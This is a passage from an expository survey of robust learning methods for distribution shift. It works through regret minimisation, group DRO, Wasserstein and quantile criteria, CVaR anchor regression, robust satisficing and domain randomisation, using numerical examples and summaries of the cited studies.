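| Mean μ | Lowest achievable risk | Risk of f = 1/2 | Risk of f = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| 0.625 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
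| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |

Compared with predicting 1/2, the regret-minimising prediction raises expected loss by about 0.06 if the outcome is a coin toss and lowers it by about 0.19 if the outcome is certain. Agarwal and Zhang point out that predicting 1/2 has the lower regret whenever μ is below 5/8.

### The guarantee and the algorithm

In the general method, the builder has n training examples and a finite list of candidate targets. Each candidate is a set of importance weights w that turn the source distribution into that target. Write R̂(f, w) for the weighted average loss of model f on the training data. Training looks for the model f that minimises

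max over w of [ R̂(f, w) − min over g of R̂(g, w) ].

Agarwal and Zhang assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, that they change smoothly enough with the prediction, and that the weights have an upper limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's regret in every candidate environment is then at most

r* + C × max over w of [ √(σ²d/n) + Bd/n ].

Here r* is the lowest worst-case regret that any available model could reach with unlimited data. It is small only if a single model is close to the best in every candidate environment, and more examples do not reduce it. The rest comes from having limited data. For each candidate, σ² is a bound on the mean squared weight and B is a bound on the largest weight. C is a constant, and d grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, the richness of the model class and the certainty required. Since n/σ² is roughly the effective sample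 size, the part due to limited data depends mostly on the candidate with the fewest effective examples. In the street-camera example, the 1,000 images would count as 360 for the even split of day and night.

Minimising worst-case risk has a similar guarantee, but with the lowest worst-case risk in place of r*. Suppose one model is the best in two environments, with a noise variance of 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Minimising regret then guarantees a risk close to 1 in the first environment, while minimising worst-case risk only guarantees a risk of at most about 9 in both.

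Regret can also be easier to estimate, because subtracting the best model's loss on the same examples cancels much of the noise. For squared loss and a convex model class (one that contains every weighted average of its members), the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n if r* is close to zero. Under the same assumptions, Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with only two candidates in which the error of worst-case risk training shrinks no faster than 1/√n.

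Their algorithm alternates between a learner and an adversary:

1. For each candidate, train a model on the weighted data and record its loss as the lowest achievable.
2. Give all candidates the same probability.
3. The learner trains a model that minimises the weighted loss averaged over the candidates with these probabilities.
4. The adversary computes this model's regret in each candidate, multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(η × regret), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
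5. Return to step 3.

This closely resembles the group DRO algorithm, but it uses regret in place of loss, and the learner trains a whole model in each round instead of taking one step. Suppose the builder runs T rounds with a suitable step size and then picks one of the T models at random. In each of the m candidate environments, that model's expected regret on the training data is at most the lowest possible worst-case regret plus 2B√(ln m / T).

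Agarwal and Zhang also state that at least one of the T models must meet this bound by itself, but that is not true for every model class. The three models from the discussion of group DRO, with losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), are a counterexample. The lowest loss in each environment is zero, so regret equals loss and the third model has the lowest worst-case regret. The learner never picks it, because under every weighting one of the other two models has a lower average loss.

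The algorithm also takes a lot of computation. For n examples, Agarwal and Zhang suggest n² rounds to keep the remaining error below the error from limited data, so 1,000 examples would require a million training runs.

### When worst-case risk is the better rule

Agarwal and Zhang give an example against their own method, with three functions and two distributions. One of the risks in the example is 0.5 plus a small amount, set here to 0.01.

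| Function | Risk in 1 | Risk in 2 | Highest risk | Regret in 1 | Regret in 2 | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

The regret rule chooses f₂ and the worst-case rule chooses f₃. Choosing f₂ is hard to defend here, since f₃ is only 0.01 worse under the first distribution and 0.5 better under the second.

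The problem comes from f₁, which has no risk under the first distribution. The other two models therefore both have a regret of about 0.5 there, and the regret rule chooses between them based on a tiny difference. If the builder removes f₁, the lowest achievable risk under the first distribution rises to 0.5. The highest regret is then 0.5 for f₂ and 0.01 for f₃, so the regret rule switches to f₃. Its choice between f₂ and f₃ thus depends on whether f₁ is available, even though neither rule would have chosen f₁. This can't happen with worst-case risk, because removing a model does not change the risks of the rest.

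A builder who minimises regret has to consider which models count as available. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could make this a problem in practice. A flexible model that memorised the few examples from a small hospital would have zero loss on them, which would raise the regret at that hospital of every model that had not memorised them.

### Regret in a Wasserstein ball

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, apply the regret rule to candidate sets defined by Wasserstein distance. They compare a decision with the best single decision for each candidate distribution. (A stricter version of regret compares it with the best decision for each outcome, as if the builder had perfect foresight.)

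The main example is a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 each, sells them at 2, and must order before knowing demand. Past demand is a sample of 1,000 values with a mean of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. The candidate set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance 10 of that sample.

| Method | Order | Lowest expected profit | Highest expected profit | Highest regret |
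|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case profit | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

The worst-case order raises the lowest expected profit by only 0.21 over ERM, about 0.1 per cent, and has the largest maximum regret of the three orders. Compared with the worst-case order, the regret order lowers the lowest expected profit by 1.02 and the maximum regret by 5.72. It is also larger than the ERM order, so minimising regret is not a compromise between ERM and the worst case. A missed sale costs the newsvendor 1.90 and an unsold paper only 0.10, so ordering too few is the more expensive mistake. At a higher purchase price, minimising regret can instead lead to a smaller order than ERM.

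Critics have objected that regret rules can become more optimistic as the candidate set grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether the rules become more or less optimistic should depend on how much is at stake on each side. That seems right for a newsvendor who can afford a bad day, but a business that would go bankrupt below some level of profit still has a reason to look at the worst-case profit itself.

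In many smooth problems, the regret rule gives nearly the same decision as ERM. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that, if ERM has a unique solution and the loss is smooth enough, a small radius δ shifts the regret decision by an amount that vanishes faster than δ, while worst-case decisions typically shift in proportion to δ. For losses that are jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantity, ERM minimises worst-case regret at every radius. In the simplest case, predicting a number with squared loss, the true mean could lie up to δ above or below the sample mean, so the sample mean is the midpoint of the range, as 3/4 was in the earlier example.

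Minimising worst-case regret gives different answers from ERM when the loss has kinks, as the newsvendor's does, or when the radius is large. For a single product, Fiechtner and Blanchet can still find the best order efficiently. For more general piecewise linear losses, they prove that even computing the worst-case regret of one decision is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Worst-case risk is tractable for the same losses. Their approximation for regret needs only one convex program and stays close to the exact answer in their experiments.

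The lowest worst-case regret also depends on the set of available models. In their least-squares regression example, the data cannot determine all the coefficients and no fit is perfect. If the builder limits the size of the coefficients, the lowest worst-case regret goes to zero as the radius shrinks, but it rises more steeply with the radius when the limit is looser. Without a limit, it approaches the ERM fit's mean squared error on the data instead. For a small radius, minimising worst-case regret gives roughly the smallest coefficients that fit the data best, under any limit loose enough to allow them, so the limit affects the regret much more than the coefficients chosen.

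### Groups with unequal noise

Linear regression shows exactly when a noisy group takes over. For a group whose best coefficients are βₖ and whose unavoidable error variance is σₖ², Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, write the risk of coefficients θ as

(θ − βₖ)ᵀ Σₖ (θ − βₖ) + σₖ²,

where Σₖ describes the spread of the inputs. The regret is the same expression without σₖ².

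In an invented example with a single coefficient and Σ = 1, two groups have best slopes of 1 and 3 and noise variances of 1 and 6. At a slope of 3, the first group's risk is 5 and the second's is 6. Any other slope raises the second group's risk, so group DRO selects 3, which is best for the second group but leaves the first with a regret of 4. Minimising the largest regret gives a slope of 2, where both groups have a regret of 1. In general, group DRO selects one group's best coefficients if that group's noise variance is at least as large as every other group's risk under those coefficients.

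If the inputs have the same spread in every group, the regret solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the groups' best coefficients. Noise no longer affects the solution, but a single group far from the rest stretches the ellipsoid and moves its centre, even if that group has few patients.

Mo and colleagues also extend the guarantee to groups absent from the training data by treating the observed groups as a random sample from a larger population of groups. One part of the excess worst-case regret then shrinks as the smallest group gets more examples, and the other shrinks as the number of observed groups grows. For the second part, they assume that sampled groups come close to the worst possible group often enough.

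The simulations used 100 training groups of 1,000 cases each and 10,000 new test groups. When all groups had equal noise, group DRO and the regret method had the same solution in the limit of infinite data. As the noise became more unequal, group DRO's worst-case regret rose substantially, while the regret method's stayed roughly constant.

Data on kidney transplants gave less reason to prefer minimising regret. Mo and colleagues predicted the time until a transplant failed or the patient died, using 41,799 patients from 100 US transplant centres. All the methods they compared had similar worst-case regret on the original data, and ordinary training on the pooled data did slightly better than the rest. The regret method had an advantage only after they altered the data from one influential centre. Adding noise to its outcomes hurt group DRO most, and changing the relation between inputs and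 outcomes hurt pooled training considerably. The regret method protected against these changes, but the real differences between centres were apparently too small for that protection to matter.

### Estimating what is achievable

The builder has to estimate the lowest achievable risk in each environment, usually by training one extra model per environment. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage method that trains these models, estimates their risks on fresh examples, and then solves the game between learner and adversary with those estimates held fixed. If each stage uses T examples from each of m environments, the error for convex problems shrinks in proportion to √(log m / T), which is nearly the fastest rate any method can achieve. The method also takes much less computation than retraining a model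 in every round. The paper also gives a version that updates everything together and can stop at any time.

Zhang and colleagues show that errors in the estimates add at most twice the largest error to the final gap. An error that is the same in every environment does no harm, because it leaves the differences between their regrets unchanged.

When there are very many environments, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the extra models with one shared reference model, such as the one with the lowest average risk. This takes much less compute, but it measures improvement over the reference rather than true regret. If the reference fits a small group poorly, as models trained to minimise average risk often do, that group will seem to have little room for improvement.

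Konti and colleagues tested how much the estimates matter by training the same networks to minimise either worst-group risk or worst-group regret. They used groups of synthetic patients with different recorded tests, some much noisier than others. In the first setting, the largest group has 4,000 patients and very noisy tests. Its lowest achievable loss is 1.01, compared with 1.10 for a model that ignores the tests. The smallest group has 100 patients and accurate tests, and its lowest achievable loss is 0.15. The table shows the highest regret of any group, so lower is better.

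| Data | Trained for risk | Trained for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, smallest group 100 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
| Synthetic, smallest group 30 | 0.672 | 0.653 |
| Synthetic, no shared tests, smallest group 100 | 0.270 | 0.124 |
| Synthetic, no shared tests, smallest group 30 | 0.460 | 0.195 |
| US health survey | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Breast scans | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Heart disease, four hospitals | 0.197 | 0.276 |

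In the first row, training for risk concentrated on the largest group, whose regret had already fallen to 0.02, and left the smallest with a regret of 0.51. The second row shows almost no difference because both objectives favoured the smallest group, which had so little data that its loss was also the highest. On the health survey, the groups' estimated achievable losses were close (0.24 to 0.28), so there was little for the regret rule to correct.

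In the heart data, one Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, so its lowest achievable loss was hard to estimate. Konti and colleagues estimated it at 0.238 by cross-validation, then subtracted a margin for uncertainty, because too high an estimate would understate regret. The wide margin lowered the estimate to 0.076, which probably makes the room for reducing the loss at that hospital look much larger than it is.

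Training for regret did worse on these data, but the scores in the table use the same doubtful estimates. Its highest loss at any hospital, which can be measured without those estimates, was slightly lower, at 0.558 against 0.589. We cannot tell which of the two models has the lower worst-case regret without a reliable estimate of the loss achievable at the Swiss hospital.

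## What lies between one guess and the worst case?

Minimising regret stops an environment where no model does well from dominating training, but the rule still takes a maximum, so one far-fetched environment in the candidate set can determine which model the builder gets. Builders often have information that the set leaves out, such as roughly how likely each environment is or how far the target could be from the source. Some criteria use this information to soften the maximum. Others keep the maximum but discard environments that look implausible given data from the target. Each has a parameter that controls how cautious it is, and choosing its value is usually harder than running the algorithm.

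The earlier example with three models shows how the dials work. Environments A, B and C have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. In those environments, model G has error rates of 5%, 12% and 40%, model M has 8%, 10% and 22%, and model R has 15%, 15% and 16%.

### Doing well with a chosen probability

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat environments as random draws, so a model's risk in the next environment is itself a random number. The builder chooses a probability κ, and quantile risk minimisation looks for the model f with the smallest t that satisfies

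P[ R(f, Q) ≤ t ] ≥ κ, where Q is a random environment.

Raising κ makes the rule more cautious. At κ = 0.5 it minimises the risk in the median environment, and at κ = 1 it minimises the highest risk in any environment with positive probability. At κ = 0.9, t is 12 per cent for G, 10 for M and 15 for R, so the rule picks M.

Environment C has no influence on that choice. M could get every case in C wrong and still be chosen, because A and B account for 95 per cent of the probability. Choosing this way may suit a company that can withdraw its product from the few places where it fails, but not a hospital network that has to treat patients everywhere.

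In practice the builder has one measured risk per training environment and must estimate the quantile from those. Simply sorting the risks would imply that no future environment can be worse than the worst one so far. Eastwood and colleagues instead smooth the distribution by placing a small bell curve around each risk, which gives it a tail beyond the highest. A simpler version fits a single bell curve to all the risks, and the estimated quantile is then

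(mean of the risks) + z × (standard deviation of the risks),

with z = 1.28 for κ = 0.90 and z = 2.33 for κ = 0.99. A high κ therefore penalises models whose risk varies between environments.

Their test with coloured digits shows the effect of the tail. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicts the answer with 80 and 90 per cent accuracy in the two training environments but only 10 per cent in the test environment, while shape is 75 per cent accurate in all three. A model that uses only colour therefore has training errors of 20 and 10 per cent, and one that uses only shape has an error of 25 per cent in both. Worst-case training over the two environments selects colour, because its larger error is 20 per cent and shape's is 25. With a single bell curve and κ = 0.99, the quantile rule estimates the colour model's error as 15 + 2.33 × 7.07, or about 31 per cent. The estimate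 for shape is still 25 per cent, so the rule selects shape.

The experiment roughly matched this arithmetic. Ordinary training reached 27.9 per cent accuracy in the test environment, group DRO 29.0 and the quantile method 71.4, compared with 72.1 for a network trained on grey digits. The quantile method achieved this only when it started from a network that had already received some ordinary training. From a random start, it reached 53.4 per cent. So with a high κ, the method can be more cautious than worst-case training over the known environments.

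A larger test used photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the loss over the test cameras.

| Training objective | Mean | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, κ = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
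| Quantile, κ = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, κ = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, κ = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, κ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst camera, and κ = 0.90 beat both on every measure. It's odd that a method aimed at bad environments also had a lower mean than ERM. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample and that the test cameras in this collection tend to be harder than the training ones. If the test cameras are harder, the worse training cameras were a better guide to an ordinary test camera than the average training camera.

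On a molecule dataset with 43,793 test environments, the mean loss was 0.051 for ERM and 0.053 for κ = 0.99. The highest loss fell from 16.04 to 7.16, but the environments average only 3.6 molecules each, and the 99th percentile fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. On five image collections with four or six environments each, the same method's average accuracy was 64.1 per cent, compared with 63.3 for ERM, 60.9 for group DRO and 64.6 for the best of the nine methods tested.

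### Averaging over the worst environments

CVaR over environments takes the bad cases beyond the quantile into account by averaging the risk over the worst fraction α of environments. If environment i has probability wᵢ, the criterion is

max over q of [ q₁R(f, Q₁) + … + qₖR(f, Qₖ) ], with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ wᵢ/α and weights q that sum to 1.

The cap works as it does for single examples, except that the adversary now reweights whole environments. At α = 0.2 it can give C a weight of at most 0.25, with the rest going to B. The average over the worst 20 per cent is then 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 12 = 19 for G, 13 for M and 15.25 for R, so the criterion selects M. At α = 0.05 only C counts and it selects R, while at α = 1 it is the expected error and selects G. If M failed completely in C, its average at α = 0.2 would rise to 32.5 and the criterion would select R instead. The choice made by the quantile rule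 at κ = 0.9 would not change.

When there are few environments, lowering α soon turns the criterion into group DRO. This happens once α is no larger than the smallest environment probability, because the adversary can then put all its weight on any one environment. With ten equally likely hospitals, it happens at α = 0.1.

Like group DRO, CVaR over environments can put too much weight on noisy environments. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, addresses this by splitting the squared error in environment e into two parts:

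Rₑ = μₑ² + σₑ².

Here μₑ is the mean residual, which shows whether predictions in that environment are systematically too low or too high, and σₑ² is the variance of the residuals around that mean. Label noise raises σₑ² but does not change μₑ. Londschien points out that input noise affects σₑ² differently for different models, so minimising regret, which subtracts the same amount from every model's risk, cannot remove its effect.

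Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies extra caution only to the systematic part. It minimises

Σ wₑσₑ² + γ × Σ wₑμₑ².

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. Under a linear model in which environments differ by additive shifts, the objective equals the highest risk over an ellipsoid of shifts. The shifts seen in training determine the shape of the ellipsoid and γ determines its size.

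Rare, large shifts can force the whole ellipsoid to grow. In Londschien's example, 90 per cent of the training data have a shift of 1 unit, up or down, in one input, and 10 per cent have a shift of 3 units in another. The mean squared shift is 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the second, so the ellipsoid is a circle. To include the rare shifts, its squared radius 0.9γ must reach 9, so γ has to be 10. The model then also guards against shifts of 3 units in the first input, which never moved by more than 1, and this makes it less accurate in the common environments.

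CVaR anchor regression replaces the average of μₑ² with its CVaR:

Σ wₑσₑ² + γ × CVaR_α(μₑ²).

With α = 0.1, the penalty is based on the worst tenth of the shifts, and γ = 1 is enough to include the rare ones. The gain depends on the shifts being lopsided in this way. If they follow a bell curve, then with unlimited data, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 give the same solution as ordinary anchor regression with γ of about 4.4, so the builder gains nothing from the extra parameter α.

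Small environments need care because a mean residual over few cases is rarely zero, even without a shift. With 10 cases and a residual variance of 1, chance alone raises the estimate of μₑ² by 0.1 on average, and the CVaR may then pick out small hospitals because of this noise. In simulations of three examples, a smaller α reduced both the typical risk and the risk in unlucky samples when there were at least 1,000 training cases. With fewer cases, it sometimes increased the risk in one of the three.

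Londschien also tried the method on New York taxi fares, training on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and testing on 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. The 261 pickup zones served as environments. For a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, lowering α and γ together reduced the average risk in the worst tenth of zones while the mean risk stayed about the same. But the comparison matches models by their mean risk in April 2020, which nobody would have known in July 2019, so it shows that better settings existed but not how a builder would have found them.

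### Mixing the guess with the worst case

A builder without probabilities for the environments can still decide how much weight the worst case deserves. If P is the guess, the criterion is

(1 − β) × R(f, P) + β × max over i of R(f, Qᵢ).

β = 0 is best-guess training and β = 1 is worst-case training. Since risk is an average, the sum is also the highest risk over a smaller candidate set, in which each target consists of a share 1 − β of the guess and a share β of one original candidate. In the three-model example with A as the guess, every model does worst in C, so the criterion equals the expected error already worked out for A and C alone, with β as the probability of C.

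Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, study this sum with the training data as the guess and a Wasserstein ball around them as the candidate set. They argue that the sum can correct estimates of the achievable loss. The minimum that ERM finds on its training data is below the achievable loss on average, and the worst-case minimum is above it, so for any sample size some intermediate β makes the estimate right on average. The proof doesn't give the value of that β, and an accurate estimate of the loss doesn't by itself make the model better.

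They tested the method on pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 1 and 7, using 100 random splits into training and test images. The weighted sum did best and ordinary training did worst, with similar accuracy for values of β from 0.3 to 0.7. The weighted sum was also less sensitive than pure worst-case training to a badly chosen radius, as expected, since the worst case is only part of its objective.

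However, random splits of one dataset contain no deployment shift, so the test shows only protection against overfitting. The theory also addresses overfitting, because it requires β to shrink towards zero as the training set grows, which makes sense if the only worry is a small sample. A model trained on daytime images and used at night will face the same shift however many daytime images its builder collects, so the builder has no reason to let β shrink to zero.

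### Fixing an acceptable loss

Robust satisficing turns the question around. The builder states an acceptable loss τ under the training distribution P, and the method looks for the model whose loss rises above τ most slowly as the target moves away. Formally, it finds the model f with the smallest k that satisfies

R(f, Q) ≤ τ + k × d(Q, P) for every distribution Q,

where d is the Wasserstein distance. No radius limits Q, so the method makes some promise about every target, though the promise gets weaker with distance.

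Suppose A is the training environment, B is 1 unit away from it and C is 2 units away. A builder who accepts 10 per cent error in A rules out R. For G, k is the larger of (12 − 10)/1 and (40 − 10)/2, which is 15. For M, it is the larger of 0 and (22 − 10)/2, which is 6, so the method picks M. The next table shows which model each dial setting leads to.

| Criterion | Picks G | Picks M | Picks R |
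|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, κ | up to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| CVaR over environments, α | above 0.60 | 0.11 to 0.60 | below 0.11 |
| Weighted sum with guess A, β | below 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.54 | above 0.54 |
| Robust satisficing, τ in per cent | 5 to 8 | 8 to 15 | 15 or more |

Each criterion can select any of the three models, so here the setting matters more than the criterion. The criteria differ in what the builder must know to choose a setting.

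*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares satisficing with Wasserstein DRO by bounding the regret of each in the target. D is the distance between source and target, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. Apart from sampling error and a term that all three methods share, the bounds have two parts.

| Method | Part due to the shift | Price of caution |
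|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × D | none |
| DRO with radius r | L × (the part of D beyond r) | how much the loss of the source's best model can rise within r |
| Satisficing with τ set ε above the lowest training loss | k × D | ε |

The DRO bound excludes the first r units of the shift, while the satisficing bound grows by k instead of L for every unit, and k is never more than L.

In a small example of theirs, the builder picks a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z is always 1 in the source. ERM picks x = 1. DRO with any radius below 1 does too, so it adds no protection. Satisficing with ε = 0.6 picks x = 0.4. If z turns out to be 3, the loss is 0.2 for satisficing and 2 for the other two. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6 for satisficing and 0 for the other two. Satisficing does better if z is negative or above about 1.43.

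For convex problems, Li and colleagues cite a result that DRO and satisficing share one family of solutions, so a suitable radius r can give the same solution as a given τ. In practice, the methods then differ in how well a builder can translate partial knowledge into r or τ. If only the size of the shift is known, DRO has the better bounds, because the builder can use that size as the radius. If the direction is known but the builder badly underestimates the size, satisficing can be better. For example, when k is half of L, satisficing has the smaller shift term if the guessed shift is at most half the true one.

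Simulations of a shop that stocks two products mostly agreed. When the size of the change in demand was known but its direction was random, DRO had lower losses overall than satisficing. Satisficing also did worse than ERM, and it deteriorated as the shift grew. A likely reason is that Li and colleagues set τ to the worst loss that ERM's order could incur within the known distance, which allows more loss when the shift is larger.

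In a second simulation, ten shops had to order stock before an increase in demand of known direction. Both robust methods generally beat ERM when the builder underestimated the increase, and satisficing had the lowest cost when the underestimate was large. When the builder overestimated the increase, DRO led the shops to order far too much stock if early orders cost a sixth as much as emergency orders, but it could beat satisficing if they cost two thirds as much.

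### Shrinking the set with target data

A builder who has some data from the target can still prepare for the worst case but change the set of candidate environments. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for patient populations that resemble a mixture of several known ones, such as people of mixed ancestry. The builder has labelled data from each source population but only unlabelled inputs from the target.

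1. Find the shares ρ₁, …, ρₖ of the source populations whose mixture best matches the target inputs.
2. For each input x, compute the probability ηᵢ(x) that it came from source i. With equal shares, an input three times as common in source 1 as in source 2 gets 0.75 and 0.25.
3. Use these probabilities to mix the sources' relations between input and label, which gives a best guess for the target.
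4. Let an adversary replace a share of up to s of that guess with any mixture of the source relations, and train for the worst result.

The candidate set is therefore

(1 − s) × [ η₁(x)p₁(y | x) + … + ηₖ(x)pₖ(y | x) ] + s × [ δ₁p₁(y | x) + … + δₖpₖ(y | x) ],

where the adversary chooses the weights δ and can also choose a smaller s. This has the same form as the weighted sum of guess and worst case. With the limit on s at 0 the builder trusts the guess completely, and at 1 the set contains every mixture of the sources. The method scores models by how much variance they explain, so a noisy source does not dominate.

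In simulations with five sources, Zhan and colleagues chose the limit on s by testing candidate values on 20 labelled target cases, and the chosen limit was usually close to the true deviation from the guess. When that deviation was 0.35, the method's worst-case error was about 17 per cent lower than that of pure worst-case training and 30 per cent lower than that of an average of the source models weighted by the estimated shares. When the deviation was small, the weighted average did about as well as the method. The method's error was still 94 per cent of the variance of the outcome, so the gains were modest in absolute terms.

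They also predicted a blood measurement related to high-density lipoprotein from 27 genetic variants. They trained on six groups defined by race and sex, tested on people of mixed or unrecorded race, and tuned the method on 50 labelled people from each target group. In UK Biobank, a large research database, the method explained 3.1 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.5 per cent for pure worst-case training. In a Boston hospital system, the figures were 1.95 and 0.15 per cent. Simple and weighted averages of the source models often did worse than predicting the mean for everybody. Pure worst-case training avoided that, but only by shrinking its coefficients almost to zero. The new method kept most of its advantage when the tuning data came from one health system and the test patients from the other.

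This approach assumes that the sources together contain roughly the right relation between inputs and labels. Kostin and colleagues consider what a builder can achieve when an input that never shifted in training shifts at deployment. Anchor regression prepares for larger versions of the shifts in the training data, so it doesn't protect against a shift in a new direction. The training data may not even determine a model's worst-case risk.

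An invented example in their linear setting shows why. Ordinary regression finds a slope of 2 between an input with variance 1 and the outcome. The input may really have an effect of 2, or it may have an effect of 1 while a hidden common cause supplies the rest. Both explanations fit the training data equally well, but they differ once something pushes the input up or down in deployment. If the mean squared push is M and the true effect is θ, a model with slope b has an excess risk over the training noise of

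(2 − b)² + M × (θ − b)².

With M = 4, the ordinary slope of 2 has an excess of 0 if θ is 2 and of 4 if θ is 1. A slope of 1.5 has an excess of 1.25 in either case. Kostin and colleagues propose minimising the highest worst-case risk over all explanations that fit the training data, which gives a slope of 1.5 if θ could be anywhere between 1 and 2.

Unlabelled target inputs help by putting an upper limit on the shift. If they showed that M was only 0.1, the same rule would give a slope of about 1.9, close to ordinary regression. But the builder cannot learn θ from the inputs, so some caution remains however many are collected. On gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind the best achievable error as more of the test data came from unseen environments, and the new rule generalised better. The proof that the rule is optimal covers only the linear model.

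### Where the probabilities come from

Quantile risk and CVaR over environments need a distribution over environments, and builders usually have only a handful of environments to estimate it from. Eastwood and colleagues assume that training and deployment environments are independent draws from the same distribution. They suggest that a builder could come close to meeting this assumption by picking 100 US hospitals at random, labeling data from them, training with the desired κ, and deploying to all US hospitals. They concede that this is expensive, that hospitals share funders and suppliers and so aren't independent, and that new hospitals may differ from old ones. Most multi-hospital datasets come from whichever hospitals agreed to take part, not from a random sample.

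Even a perfect random sample gives little information about rare environments if it is small. Suppose a builder fixes a model before seeing any of m sampled hospitals. A new hospital is as likely as any of the others to be the worst of the m + 1, so the chance that it is worse than all m is 1/(m + 1). With five hospitals that chance is 17 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 99. Training on the sampled hospitals raises the chance, because it lowers the risk at those hospitals in particular. With few environments, the estimate at a κ of 0.99 therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail, which depends on how the builder smooths the risks. Eastwood and colleagues accept that κ then still controls caution but no longer has a precise meaning as a probability.

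CVaR is just as exposed to errors in the estimated probabilities. If environments like C make up 5 per cent of the total, a random sample of ten contains none of them 60 per cent of the time. A builder who estimates C's probability by counting will get either 0 or at least 10 per cent. With B's probability kept at 0.15 and α at 0.2, an estimate of 0 leads to M and an estimate of 10 per cent leads to R. The choice of model therefore depends on whether the sample happened to include one rare environment.

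The builder also has to decide whether to weight hospitals equally or by their number of patients. Equal weights describe the next hospital to buy the system, while weights based on patient numbers describe the next patient. If one hospital treats 80 per cent of the patients, the two distributions can be very different, and data cannot determine which one the builder should care about.

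## How do the strategies compare when training happens in simulation?

A builder with records from ten hospitals cannot easily get more environments, but one who trains in simulation can create them by changing a few numbers, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. That builder must still decide which environments to simulate and whether to train for the average or the worst of them. Training for the average works well when the builder has measured the real system closely. Minimizing the largest regret has an advantage when measurements are few or when the environments that matter are rare in training.

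### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. Researchers call the trained model a policy. Trial and error is slow and destructive on a physical robot, so builders usually train the policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot.

No simulator matches the machine exactly. Domain randomisation allows for this by drawing new simulator settings θ from a fixed distribution D for each training episode. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average return,

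E[ V(π, θ) ], where θ comes from D,

and V(π, θ) is the expected return under settings θ. This is the rule with weighted candidates again, and so one spread-out guess about the deployment environment.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the method to 2017, when Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation, and their policy pushed objects on a real robot with no further training. OpenAI then trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, widening the ranges of the randomised values as the policy improved. Developers still choose these ranges largely by trial and error.

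### Why wide ranges make policies cautious

Training for average performance over wide parameter ranges can produce policies about as cautious as those from worst-case training, although averaging should in principle make them less so. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, using a real model car on a 17-metre track. They fitted a simulator to 36 minutes of driving, then trained policies while multiplying the simulator's parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Each policy then drove 20 laps on the real track.

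As the range of tyre friction widened, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed off the track less. Randomising all the vehicle's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, led to slower laps and more straying than randomising friction alone.

An invented example shows how an average can have this effect. Suppose a fast line through a corner saves 0.2 seconds, but the car spins and loses 5 seconds if friction is more than 5 per cent below its usual value. The fast line is faster on average only if the chance of low friction is below 0.2/5.2, or about 4 per cent. If friction has a standard deviation of 0.02, that chance is 0.6 per cent, so the policy should take the fast line. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the chance is 16 per cent, so the policy should slow down on every lap, including the many with normal friction.

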